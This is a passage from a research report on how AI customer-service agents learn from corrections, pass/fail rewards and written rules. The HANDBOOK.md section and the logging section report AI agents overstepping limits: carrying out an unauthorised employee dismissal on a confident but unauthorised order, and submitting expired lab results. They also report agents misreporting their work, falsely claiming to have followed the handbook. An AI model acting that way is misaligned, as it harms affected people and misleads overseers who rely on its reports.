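| Edits by a simple program guided by the reports, about 2,500 candidates | $99.70 |
| Language model with shuffled reports | $94.30 |

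The model came so close to the benchmark that the remaining difference could be chance. The last row is another placebo, in which Zhu and Chang kept the reports' format but attached their contents to the wrong regions. Revenue fell below that of the starting table. That run had only 200 proposals, but 100 were enough to reach $105.50 with correct reports. Reports in the same format therefore helped or hurt depending on whether their contents were attached to the right regions.

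But besides locating errors, the reports show the benchmark's mix of prices in each region and recommend whether to move prices up or down, so they give an approximate version of the right answer. The direct conversion closed 86% of the revenue gap between the starting table and the benchmark without any reasoning by a language model. The model raised that to 95%.

An airline could write a similar report, telling its agent that human clerks offer certificates to most eligible customers who complain about a delay and keep their booking, while the agent offers them to none. That would expose the false condition without stating the right action for any single customer. But the hotel result depended on testing many candidates in a simulator, which an airline can't do with real passengers. Prices also lie on a scale, so a small change in the right direction usually brings the table closer to the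 benchmark. Edits to a clause with a wrong condition may bring no such improvement until one of them removes the condition.

### Comments instead of scores

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) makes a much-cited case for feedback in words. Its program, also called GEPA, improves the instructions an AI system works under. It runs the system on a few tasks, then has a language model read the traces, scores and written comments and propose new instructions, which GEPA keeps if they score better. The paper compares this with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts the model itself and learns only from scores. On six kinds of task with the small model Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average score from 45.2 to 54.9 with about 3,900 attempts per kind of task, while GRPO reached 48.9 with 24,000.

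The comments varied from task to task, and so did GEPA's lead:

| Task | What the comments contained | GEPA's lead over GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that need several documents | The documents still missing | 19.0 points |
| HoVer, checking claims against several documents | The documents found and still missing | 13.7 points |
| PUPA, answering without leaking private data | Separate scores for quality and privacy | 5.2 points |
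| IFBench, following exact instructions | The instructions met and not met | 2.7 points |

GEPA's lead was largest where the comments named the missing item, which is close to stating the right action. On two sets of mathematics problems, GEPA was 6 points behind on one and 0.7 points ahead on the other. This pattern fits the other experiments, but the tasks differ in too many ways for it to be strong evidence.

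The comparison with GRPO also cannot isolate the value of the comments, because GEPA rewrites instructions while GRPO changes the model. A better check is to give the same comments to other programs that rewrite instructions. Agrawal and colleagues did roughly this with GPT-4.1 Mini. GEPA raised the average score by 12.2 points, while TextGrad and Trace, which used nearly the same comments, raised it by 6.1 and 3.3. MIPROv2, which searches mainly by score, raised it by 5.6, more than Trace did with comments. How a system uses feedback evidently matters about as much as what the feedback contains.

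Comments can also lead a system to memorise particular cases. When *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tested GEPA on command-line tasks, GEPA's instructions grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first set of tasks and to 195 after the second. Much of the added text was lessons about individual tasks, and the instructions learned on the first set transferred badly to the second.

### Why location sometimes adds so little

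In the five-step example from learning theory, pointing to the first error saved far more attempts than naming the correction did. In the text games, the models had the position of the failed command in every condition, so the results, which seem to contradict the example, show only how much the permitted commands add when the location is already known. In RefineBench and the rubric experiment, the models start without a location, and pointing to the requirement gives large gains in both.

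The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a learner knows which step is wrong, and that step has *S* equally likely options, one of which has just failed. If the learner never repeats an option, its chance of finding the right one within *r* further attempts is

*r* / (*S* − 1)

for *r* up to *S* − 1. With ten options and three attempts left, as in a game with four plans, this is 3/9, or 33%. With two options, a single attempt is enough. A learner that hears the right option needs only one attempt in either case. Location is therefore worth most when there are few options or many attempts, and the hotel model had 2,500.

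The formula also assumes that the learner tracks what has failed and tries something new. Ray and Goyal's small models may not have done this. On a subset of 15 games with the raw error, Qwen won four and Llama two, whether the limit was four plans or eight. An ideal learner would have used the extra plans to eliminate more options.

In the delay case, "the mistake was in how you handled the complaint" leaves the agent several options, such as a certificate, another flight or a transfer to a human colleague. "You were wrong to refuse compensation" only locates the error more exactly, but it almost tells the agent what to do instead, because the alternative to refusing is paying and the policy already sets the amount at $50 per passenger. Nobody seems to have tested such messages on a customer-service agent. If the same logic holds for these agents, a developer can just point to the wrong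 decision when it was a yes or a no, but has to state the right action when the agent was choosing among many.

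## What the required action still leaves undecided

In the delay example, four of the 32 candidate rewrites survived the developer's correction, and those four disagree about other customers.

### Customers who tell the rules apart

The table applies the four surviving rules to three new customers. All three are upset about a delay, want to keep their booking, travel alone in economy and have no insurance.

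| Surviving rule | Regular member, six-hour delay | Silver member, one-hour delay | Silver member, six-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the change-or-cancel condition for every eligible customer | Nothing | $50 | $50 |
| Drop it only for insured passengers | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Drop it only for long delays | Nothing | Nothing | $50 |
| Pay goodwill money to any upset customer | $50 | $50 | $50 |

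The regular member is a contrasting case, someone who resembles the corrected customer but should get nothing. The written policy in Sierra's benchmark forbids compensating regular members who fly economy without insurance. If the developer confirms that the agent should refuse this customer, that eliminates the goodwill rule but not the other three, because the agent would also refuse under each of them. If the four rules are equally likely, this test provides 0.81 bits of information on average.

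The silver member with the one-hour delay is a better customer to check first, because two of the four rules pay this customer $50. If $50 is correct, checking the regular member then shows which of the two remaining rules is right. If the correct payment is zero, checking the silver member with the six-hour delay shows this instead. Checking two well-chosen customers therefore provides exactly the 2 bits of information still missing after the correction. Pass/fail feedback is enough for both checks, since the only choice is whether to pay.

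Refusals are also needed to expose a rule that is too generous. An agent following such a rule pays every customer who should be paid, so no number of corrections for failing to pay can reveal the error. Every sister task that Choi and colleagues describe in detail ends with the customer getting a certificate, a cancellation, a change of airport or a replacement. An agent that sent $50 per passenger to anybody with a late flight would pass the delay tasks. The 74% pass rate on sister tasks therefore shows that the agent became more generous where it should have, but not that it stayed strict elsewhere. Only the 50 original tasks test for that strictness, and few of them are close enough to the faulty clauses to be contrasting cases.

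Developers can create contrasting cases deliberately. *EDGEGEN* (2026) generates unusual situations for tool-calling agents, and one of its lists of broken rules contains two rules that require refusals. The agent must deny compensation to a customer who fails the eligibility check, and must deny a cancellation that meets none of the conditions, without passing the customer to a human unnecessarily.

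Published versions of the delay clause also differ. The airline policy in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) has no change-or-cancel condition, but it limits certificates to a customer who complains and "explicitly asks for some compensation". The customer in the delay case never asks, so the developer's correction rules this version out. If the customer had asked, the same correction would have been consistent with this version, and the agent could not have told whether a customer has to ask.

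The neighbouring text is ambiguous too. In Sierra's original policy, the rule just before the delay clause offers $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight, with no change-or-cancel condition. An agent could conclude that the airline didn't mean the condition to apply to delays, or that it added the condition for delays on purpose.

### The insurance rule, corrected twice

Choi and colleagues trace how one PolicyBank entry, on cancelling with travel insurance, changed during a run. At first it strictly copied the written clause, which covers only health and weather. In task 44, a customer wanted to cancel all upcoming flights longer than four hours, and the agent wrongly refused because the reason was neither health nor weather. The reviewing model then broadened the entry, and the agent passed the sister tasks.

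The new entry was too broad. In task 47, the agent allowed a cancellation it should have refused. The customer wanted to cancel a basic-economy flight because of a friend's birthday, according to *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, a page from SASY, which sells policy-enforcement software. After this failure, the reviewing model distinguished unforeseen reasons, which insurance covers, from voluntary ones, which it doesn't.

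Choi and colleagues describe the final entry as "converging on the true requirement". The entry fits the narrower of their two clarifications but not the one in their appendix, which accepts any stated reason, including a friend's birthday. The answer key doesn't fully support either version, as four of the customers show.

| Reason for cancelling | Answer key | Unforeseen reasons only | Any stated reason, if insured |
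|---|---|---|---|
| Lost job | Cancel | Cancel | Cancel |
| Work conflict | Cancel | Probably cancel | Cancel |
| Change of plans | Cancel | Probably refuse | Cancel |
| Friend's birthday | Refuse | Refuse | Cancel |

The "change of plans" customer is in a sister task of task 44. Sister tasks come immediately after their parent, so the agent had already dealt with this customer when the reviewing model set its boundary at task 47. The agent passed the sister task with the broader entry and might well fail it with the final one.

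SASY's phrase "not insurance-covered" leaves open whether the birthday customer had insurance. If the customer was insured, no rule based only on whether a reason is unforeseen fits the answer key well, and the appendix's clarification gives the wrong answer. The agent with the clarification would then fail one of the 50 original tasks and lose two points, which may partly explain why it gained so little on them. If the customer had no insurance, "any stated reason" was correct. The agent's only mistake was then not checking for insurance, and the reviewing model invented a distinction to explain an execution failure.

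"You should have refused" fits both explanations. The developer could have ruled one out by adding "because a birthday isn't covered."

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) draws the line differently again, listing both social events and accidental bookings as reasons the airline doesn't cover. Any rule that depends on the stated reason favors customers who know what to say. In one of the paper's scenarios, a customer who booked by accident tries to get around the rule by calling the mistake a "change of plans". In the sister task, an insured customer who uses the same words is allowed to cancel.

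### What a stated rule adds

On the 21 sister tasks, the hand-written clarifications score 0.87 at pass^4 and required actions score 0.48, a difference of about eight tasks. At pass^1, the difference is only 0.16, or between three and four tasks. So the main benefit of stating the rule is that the agent applies it more consistently.

This is probably because the clarification has the same wording in every trial, whereas the reviewing model has to derive a rule from the required action each time and may derive a different one. Choi and colleagues kept the order of tasks the same across the four trials, so the order can't explain the variation. The simulated customer and the agent's own mistakes add some randomness, but they also affected the agent with clarifications, whose score fell by only three points between pass^1 and pass^4.

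Some of the benefit may have come from other content in the clarifications. For example, the insurance clarification also includes an instruction to ask for the customer's reason before cancelling. An agent told only "you should have cancelled" would have to work out that step for itself.

Borkakoty and colleagues ran the same 80 product-return scenarios with an ambiguous policy, a clarified policy, and a set of constraints that bound the agent to a particular resolution. The clarified policy improved 14 of 16 combinations of model and quality measure, and on average it beat the constraints on every measure. The researchers attribute this to the constraints sometimes forcing a decision that contradicted the model's own reasoning. The result suggests that agents work better with a rule they can reason from than with a prescribed outcome. It is only indirect evidence about corrections after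 a failure, because the agents received their instructions before the conversation and a language model did the scoring.

Feedback that states a wrong rule also does more damage than feedback that names a wrong action. A mistaken "you should have sent $50" is about one customer, although an agent may generalise from it. A corrected delay clause that leaves out business-class passengers would deny compensation to every one of them without insurance or a silver or gold membership.

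### When reviewers would disagree

In the cases so far, each customer had one right action, even if nobody had written down the rule behind it. Borkakoty and colleagues looked for cases with no single right action by building 40 return requests around unclear passages in Amazon's returns policy, such as the requirement that items be in "original or unused condition".

In one request, a customer whom Amazon has warned about frequent returns wants to send back headphones tested for about two hours, a wall adapter used once and an unopened laptop cover. A reviewer could defend refunding everything, refunding only the cover or, because of the warning, passing the case to a colleague.

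For ten of the 40 requests, human experts read the policy and marked every outcome that an agent might plausibly choose. They marked three to five outcomes for each request, and their selections matched exactly only 10% of the time. The researchers also tested four models on 400 scenarios, which paired each request with ten customer personalities. All four models chose the same outcome in 4.2% of scenarios, and each chose a different one in 13.3%. When the researchers repeated a subset of the scenarios, pairs of runs by the same model agreed between 29% and 70% of the time, depending on the model.

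These figures don't measure how often real policies are ambiguous, because the researchers chose the requests for their ambiguity. They kept 35 of the 40 because a model had given different answers when asked three times. But the effect also occurs outside shops. When the team combined 50 airline tasks with a policy based on Ryanair's, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 chose different outcomes in 47% of scenarios.

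In such cases, a correction may reflect the reviewer's judgment more than the policy. Suppose one reviewer says the headphones should have been refunded, and a week later another says a similar pair should not. PolicyBank's instructions allow only one entry for each thing a tool can do, so the reviewing model would have to reverse the entry or find a difference between the two customers that explains both corrections. It might settle on the brand or the hour of testing, producing a rule that looks precise but has no basis in what the company wants.

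More corrections won't fix this, because the company hasn't decided what it wants. Someone with authority has to either choose a rule or let the agent decide. If several outcomes are acceptable, the feedback should list them.

### Wrong corrections

A reviewer can also be wrong. Some of the answer keys that Princeton HAL rejected require the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids cancelling. The agent cannot tell from a correction whether it reveals a hidden requirement or repeats a clerical error.

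The 32 candidates show what unreliable corrections cost. Assume that they fall into eight actions with four candidates each, and that the reviewer names the right action 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other seven at random. When the reviewer says "$50", the probability that one of the four $50 candidates is correct is

(4 × 0.9) / (4 × 0.9 + 28 × 0.1/7) = 3.6 / 4.0 = 90%

The correction now provides 2.25 bits on average, compared with 3 from a perfect reviewer. That is still a lot of information, provided the agent keeps the other 28 candidates. If it deletes them and the reviewer was wrong, no later correction can recover the true rule. A second reviewer who independently names $50 raises the probability to 99.8%, but two reviewers who copy from the same faulty answer key are no better than one.

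Choi and colleagues assume a trusted developer and leave noisy or malicious feedback to future work, so nobody knows how well their system would work with such feedback. The closest evidence is the film-recommendation test by Li and colleagues, in which testing each named requirement before adopting it helped. A customer-service agent could do the same only if it had other cases to test a correction on.

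Faulty feedback isn't rare even in controlled experiments. Yen and colleagues reviewed how models revised their answers after feedback on instruction-following, specialist and programming tasks. Outside programming tasks with known defects, 131 of 973 revisions (13%) followed feedback that contained no valid request. An invalid request might come from a test that contradicts the task description.

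### Good corrections that the agent doesn't use

The other 842 revisions followed feedback with at least one valid request. Only 367 of them (44%) satisfied all of the feedback, while 289 (34%) satisfied some of it and 186 (22%) satisfied none. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, made these judgements. A second model put 80% of a sample in the same category, so the percentages are approximate.

Some models resubmitted the answer that had just failed, unchanged. In the programming tasks, this was true of 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions, 6% of DeepSeek V3.2's, and none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's or Gemini 3 Flash's. In the bank-account task, Sonnet got the required function name from the failed test. Qwen was shown the same test, and on its fourth attempt it correctly identified the name mismatch, attributed it to "a copy-paste error", and still used the wrong name.

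Other revisions changed the wrong part of the answer. In one task, the model plays an adviser on side jobs who must decline questions on other subjects, and a user asks whether AI makes painting irrelevant. GPT-5.2 answered the question, and the feedback pointed out that it should have declined. It kept arguing that painting still matters and changed only the job it recommended, from painting at live events to pet portraits to commissions. It failed all five attempts. A customer-service agent could make the same mistake by apologising more warmly for the delay but still not sending the certificate.

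A revision that satisfies all the feedback can still fail by breaking something that was right before. In the podcast review with 18 requirements, GPT-5.2 failed four on its first attempt, then three, two, one and one. In the last attempt, it broke a requirement it had met in the previous two, to escalate content with serious ethical problems instead of rewriting it. The model had proposed replacement wording to deal with a damaging generalisation about a group of people.

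Such breakages are rare for any single requirement. With feedback based on the rubric, a model's best later attempt failed about 2.1% of the requirements it had met at first. But if a model has 17 other requirements to preserve and each has an independent 2.1% chance of breaking, at least one will break about 30% of the time. Likewise, an agent that has just learned to compensate customers who keep their booking must still refuse compensation to the regular member in economy, and only a test with such a member will show whether it does.

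## Learning from failures in deployment

A company that wants its agent to learn from real failures needs to know how many of them come from misreading the policy. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights*, used Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, as a customer-service agent on simulated airline and retail tasks. The same model then checked, for each failed conversation, whether any sentence in its instructions would have prevented the failure. Its 715 usable diagnoses fall under four causes, each of which needs a different repair.

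| Cause of the failure | Share | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The guidance was missing | 43.8% | Add a rule |
| The guidance was in a document the agent had not opened | 3.9% | Add a rule about when to open that document |
| The guidance was unclear or wrong | 8.7% | Rewrite or delete the rule |
| The agent had read clear guidance and did not follow it | 43.6% | Keep the rule and add a more specific one |

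The bottom row shows execution failures. The other three rows total 56.4%, but not all of that is misreading. Some of the rules the model added where guidance was missing are just working methods, such as adding up the prices of all the flights in a connection before quoting a total. The share of misreadings could be anywhere from about 9% to 56%.

The percentages are approximate because they come from a small model's assessments of its own work. A more basic limit is that the written and required policies agree, because a program used the same written clauses to generate the tasks and compute the right answers. None of these failures therefore involved a hidden requirement like the delay certificate.

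Agents also break clear rules. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) put agents to work in simulated companies with handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. One university's handbook forbids starting an involuntary dismissal without written authorisation from one of two named people. A vice president who is not one of the two emails an order to dismiss an employee immediately. In every trial the researchers examined, GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal, cutting off the employee's access and announcing the departure to colleagues. In one trial it searched for the authorisation, found none and went ahead anyway.

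After nearly every failure, the agent confidently reported that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken. A correct citation shows that the agent found the rule, but not that it applied it.

When Surge AI released its benchmark in June 2026, no model passed more than 25% of trials. In July, Claude Fable 5 reached 36.2%, while the best model from any other developer scored 23.5%. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page shows later tests of newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on another benchmark. These models would probably do better on this one too.

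Each task has about 13 requirements, and an agent passes a trial only if it meets all of them. Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest reasoning setting, passed 21.9% of trials, but would have passed about 46% if one missed requirement were allowed. So in nearly a third of its failed trials, it missed only one requirement.

Panavas and colleagues looked for patterns in the failures but did not count their causes. They also revised any requirement that a correct reading of the handbook could not satisfy, so in this study too, the error lies with the agent rather than the text. Neither study can show how often real companies' policies are faulty.

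### One "fail", four possible repairs

Suppose an airline agent increases a booking to four bags and charges $100, when all four should have been free. The policy may not specify how many free bags this customer gets, or the number may be in a section the agent never opened. The policy's wording may be ambiguous, or the agent may have read a clear sentence and got the subtraction wrong.

If the shares in the table are right, identifying the cause takes about 1.5 bits of information on average. As in the delay case, the "fail" provides none of this information, because it fits every explanation equally well.

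The trace helps a little because a reviewer can see from it that the agent never opened the section on baggage. But that matters only if the section contained the answer, and the reviewer can't tell whether it did without knowing that the correct number of paid bags was zero.

### How the baggage rule got repaired

The $100 charge comes from one of the failures that Gemma diagnosed. Zhang and colleagues had split the airline's policy, without changing its wording, into an entry document and four "skills", documents that the agent opens when it needs them. The skills cover booking, modifying, cancelling and compensation. The table of free bags went into the booking skill, although the agent also needs it to modify an existing booking.

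On the ten benchmark tasks that involve baggage allowances, the agent opened the booking skill in 12 of 40 conversations. It succeeded in 6 of those and failed in the other 28. Larger models had the same trouble. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 13 of the 14 conversations in which it opened the booking skill and in only 4 of the other 26.

The repair started with a program that compared the records the agent had changed with reference records, which show what it should have changed. The agent had entered two paid bags, while the reference had zero. The program also listed the documents the agent had opened, and the booking skill was not among them. This is required-action feedback, although it came from a database rather than a person.

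Gemma then chose one of the four causes, which limited what it could change. It decided that the agent had not opened the right document, so it added a rule to the entry document that the agent should open both the modifying and the booking skill when a customer wants to change baggage. Gemma could have rewritten or deleted a rule only after diagnosing that rule as unclear or wrong, which keeps it from changing a good rule because an agent failed to follow it. The program also rejected any rule that named a particular database record or an amount that isn't in the policy, because such a rule would fit only one customer.

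Gemma then reviewed each new rule twice, looking for a different customer for whom following the rule would break the policy. The system dropped a rule if both reviews found such a customer, which removed 30 of 220 proposed edits. Most of the 30 were too broad, and in 21 of them at least one review found that the rule forbade something the policy allows. Checking scores alone would not catch every bad rule, because a rule that tells the agent to skip a required confirmation can raise the score by producing false passes.

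The system put the surviving rules through a paired retest. The agent attempted about 32 tasks six more times with the old instructions and six more times with the new ones. It had failed at half of these tasks before and had always solved the other half. The system kept the new rules only if they led to at least four more successes in total than the old ones. The batch with the baggage rule led to seven more.

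Rerunning the old instructions is useful even though the agent had already attempted those tasks, because tasks chosen for their failures tend to go better the next time by luck alone. With nothing changed, the success rate on them rose from 46.4% to 50.8%, while the rate on tasks the agent had always solved fell from 100% to 92.9%. Comparing the new results with the original ones, instead of with the rerun, would have reversed 22 of the 60 decisions to keep or discard a batch of rules.

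A batch can do well overall and still contain one harmful rule. The system therefore removed a rule if any task lost at least four successes and at least two of the failed conversations cited that rule. One removed rule had extended a basic economy procedure to other cabins.

The last step was a validation gate. The agent tried 200 separate tasks eight times each, and the system adopted the new instructions only if a weighted average of pass^1 and pass^4 went up. The researchers estimate that instructions with a true gain of one point pass a single attempt at this gate 81% of the time, and instructions with a true loss of 1.5 points pass 10% of the time. After two rounds, the agent had 51 new rules.

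The instruction to open both documents had only a modest effect. After the first round, the agent opened the booking skill in 16 of the 40 baggage conversations, up from 12. Gemma had also copied the formula for free bags into the modifying skill, and the agent now succeeded in 6 of the 24 conversations where it didn't open the booking skill.

Across all the airline tasks, pass^1 rose from 56.0% to 67.0%. The same model scores 67.5% with the whole policy in its instructions and no learned rules, so the first set of rules did little more than recover the performance lost by splitting the policy.

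This system could not have repaired the delay clause, because it never edits the policy, and the policy overrides any conflicting learned rule. The counterexample review could also easily reject a rule to send $50 to customers who keep their booking, because the written policy forbids that payment.

In the retail tasks, Gemma wrote a rule that refuses to exchange an item for an identical one, and the success rate on the tasks from which it drew the rule rose from 9 in 18 to 18 in 18. The rule would deny the customer with the broken office chair the exchange that Choi and colleagues' answer key requires. A company that suspects its written policy is flawed needs a system that lets an authorised correction override a clause, as PolicyBank does.

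### What pass/fail rewards do well

Zhang and colleagues also trained the model itself with GRPO, using only pass/fail rewards. GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If one of 16 attempts passes, the average reward is 1/16, or about 0.06, so the pass is 0.94 above average and each fail is 0.06 below. Training makes the choices in the successful attempt more likely and those in the others slightly less likely.

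If all the attempts get the same reward, each one equals the average and the model learns nothing. With a success rate of *p* and *G* attempts per group, the probability of this is

*p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*

| Success rate on the task | Chance that a group of 16 teaches nothing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 85% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 85% |

An agent that faithfully follows a faulty clause is close to the case in the top row. Without a memory, Gemini 3 Pro passed 1% of the airline sister tasks. Five out of six groups would be wasted on such an agent, and all of them would be if it never departed from the clause.

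Rewards are much more useful for a task the agent can already do some of the time. If training raises its success rate from 60% to 90%, its chance of serving four customers in a row correctly goes from 13% to 66%. Nobody has to tell the agent the right action, because it already takes that action in most attempts.

The study's results fit this. Zhang and colleagues sorted the benchmark tasks by how often the original agent solved them in four attempts, then tested the rules and the trained model separately and together. The table gives success rates in new attempts.

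| Original agent's record | Number of tasks | Rules only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, never solved | 15 | 27% | 5% | 43% |
| Airline, sometimes solved | 16 | 78% | 73% | 83% |
| Airline, always solved | 19 | 93% | 99% | 95% |
| Retail, never solved | 8 | 44% | 25% | 69% |
| Retail, sometimes solved | 51 | 72% | 69% | 78% |
| Retail, always solved | 55 | 87% | 95% | 95% |

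The rules helped most with tasks the agent had never solved, and training did best on tasks it had always solved. The 93% doesn't mean the rules did harm, because an agent that passes four times out of four has often been a bit lucky. In a check that corrects for this, the original agent scored 90% to 93% on the airline tasks it had seemed to master.

A weakness of the airline comparison is that 14 of the 15 tasks the agent had never solved depend on information that the researchers' own split had moved out of reach. A rule can give the agent a missing baggage table, while a reward can only encourage it to open the right document or guess the right number.

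A bigger problem is that the two methods got different feedback. When Gemma wrote rules, it saw the reference records, which showed the required action, while training used only a pass/fail verdict (one or zero) for each conversation. The gap between 27% and 5% could come from the difference between written rules and trained weights (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts), from the difference between required actions and verdicts, or from both. To separate these causes, researchers would have to show the rule writer only verdicts or train the weights on the required actions.

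The two methods also helped each other. In the first airline round, the new rules cut the training tasks that the agent failed in all four attempts from 71 to 42, which gave GRPO more groups with mixed results. After two rounds, the agent with both methods scored 75.5% on the airline tasks and 85.1% on the retail tasks. The same model with the whole policy in its instructions and no learning scored 67.5% and 73.2%.

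But training did not teach the model what the rules contained. Without the rules, the trained model again failed all 28 of the baggage conversations in which it skipped the booking skill. The formula had been available throughout training, so the model never had to memorize it. A company that trains a model this way has to keep supplying the rules in deployment.

### Training a model on comments

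Feedback other than rewards can also change a model's weights. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on problems that it could answer twice, the second time after reading a critique from a much larger model. They wanted to improve the first answer, because users rarely supply a critique and then wait for another try.

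Simply rewarding both the model's first answer and its answer after a critique did not reliably improve the first answer. On two of three kinds of puzzle, the model learned to use critiques, but its first answers were no better than after ordinary GRPO.

Song and colleagues tried two other methods. One trains the model to give its corrected second answer from the original question alone. The other adds a task in which the model predicts the critique. The table shows how often the first answer was right.

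| Test | Before training | Pass/fail rewards | Learning from corrected answers | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, competition mathematics | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same reward. This would happen in the first method if the critique were so good that every second answer was right. Song and colleagues therefore compare each second answer's reward with the average reward of the first answers. If 5% of the first answers were right, each correct second answer is 0.95 above that average, and the model can learn from all of them.

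Replacing the critiques with a sentence that told the model only whether its previous answer was correct made learning from corrected answers less effective on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500, so the content of the critiques mattered. But the critic had 235 billion parameters and the learner had 8 billion, so some of the improvement may come from the larger model's skill at puzzles.

*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, examines what pass/fail training leaves unsolved. After GRPO training, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training questions. The team gave the model three kinds of comment on those questions and let it revise its answers.

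| Comment on the failed answer | Questions repaired |
|---|---|
| "Incorrect" | 7.05% |
| "Incorrect", with the right final answer | 6.88% |
| A step-by-step critique | 55.37% |

Adding the right answer made no difference, which seems to conflict with the claim that stating the required action is useful. This is probably because the final answer to a mathematics problem doesn't show which step went wrong, whereas "You should have sent $50" names the step the agent missed. Feedback on a long office task could easily have the same problem as the mathematics answer. If an agent is told only what twelve records should contain at the end, it still has to work out which of its decisions led to the wrong values.

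The team's training method, Critique-GRPO, uses the critiques to learn from groups in which every attempt failed. The model revises its failed answers after reading the critiques, and the method adds some of the revisions to the group, choosing correct ones first. One correct revision is enough to give the group mixed rewards. On Qwen3-8B, the method improved the average score on eight sets of reasoning problems by about 4.5% over GRPO. This gain is much smaller than one might expect from the 55%, because in the final test the model has to solve new problems without critiques.

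Neither study involved customers or written policies. Training a model's weights is also less practical for a company whose rules change often, because removing a learned habit takes more training. An administrator can edit or delete a written rule in a minute and see exactly what has changed.

### Who can supply the right action

A benchmark comes with an answer key, but a company deploying an agent has to get corrections from other sources, each of which has drawbacks and misses some errors.

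Testers can write cases in advance and state the right outcome for each, but this takes expert time. For HANDBOOK.md, specialists wrote ten handbooks. Other specialists adapted them and drafted 824 requirements for 65 tasks, then revised the requirements over repeated runs. A clear advantage of writing cases in advance is that testers can include actions the agent must not take. These prohibitions make up 28% of the requirements.

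A program can produce cases far more cheaply once it is written. Zhang, Ren and colleagues generated 2,200 tasks with reference answers, though people reviewed 400 of them by hand. A full round of learning on both the airline and retail tasks took 84 hours on four graphics processors and cost $260 to $360. But a program that computes its answers from the written policy cannot detect errors in that policy.

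Staff who correct cases are probably the best source of information about policy gaps. When a clerk reopens a complaint and issues a $50 certificate that the agent didn't, the difference between the agent's records and the final ones shows the required action, and the company has already paid for the work. The clerk only has to add a sentence explaining why. Without that explanation, an agent can't distinguish a rule from a one-off favour, and may turn the favour into an overly broad rule.

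Customers can report that something went wrong, but they have no authority to decide what the right action was. The vice president's email in HANDBOOK.md shows how readily an agent obeys a confident message from the wrong person. Corrections should therefore reach the agent through a separate channel that only authorised staff can use.

Corrections that start with complaints also miss most errors in the customer's favor. A customer who was wrongly refused $50 may complain, but one who wrongly received $50 almost certainly won't. An agent that learns only from complaints will therefore tend to become more and more generous.

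A random sample of conversations, including those that seemed to go well, corrects for this. If a fault affects 1% of conversations, a reviewer has to check about 300 random ones for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). At three minutes each, that takes 15 hours, provided the reviewer recognises the fault on sight.

### What to log when nobody supplies it

Most conversations will never get a correction. A company can still record enough for someone to work out later what went wrong.

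| What to log | What it can show later |
|---|---|
| The version of the policy and of any learned rules | Which text the agent was working from |
| The sections that the agent opened before each change to a record | Whether it had read the relevant rule |
| Every tool call, with its inputs and results | Whether it checked the facts it relied on |
| The affected records before and after | What it actually did, and a starting point for replaying the case |
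| Later changes by staff, with the reason | The required action, and perhaps the rule |

An agent's own account of its work is poor evidence that it followed a policy. In one HANDBOOK.md task, a pharmacy may not send an insurer laboratory results more than six months old, and the result on file is one day too old. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted it anyway and reported that it had followed the procedure strictly. A reviewer could see from the log of tool calls that it never opened the file, even without knowing the right outcome.

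Logs are less helpful when the agent makes all the right checks but still makes the wrong decision. In another task, a $7,500 expense needed a manager's approval, and the only approval came from the junior analyst who had spent the money. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up five people's profiles to find out who had approved it, confused the analyst with the finance controller and cleared the expense. The log records every lookup, so a reviewer would have to know the right decision to notice the mistake.

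A gap in the policy is even harder to find from traces, because the trace contains no mistake. The only sign may be that the agent followed the written policy and a customer still complained or a clerk changed the outcome. A company can search its logs for such cases and group them by type of request and the policy sections the agent opened. Someone with authority over the policy can then rule on one case from each group, starting with the largest group.
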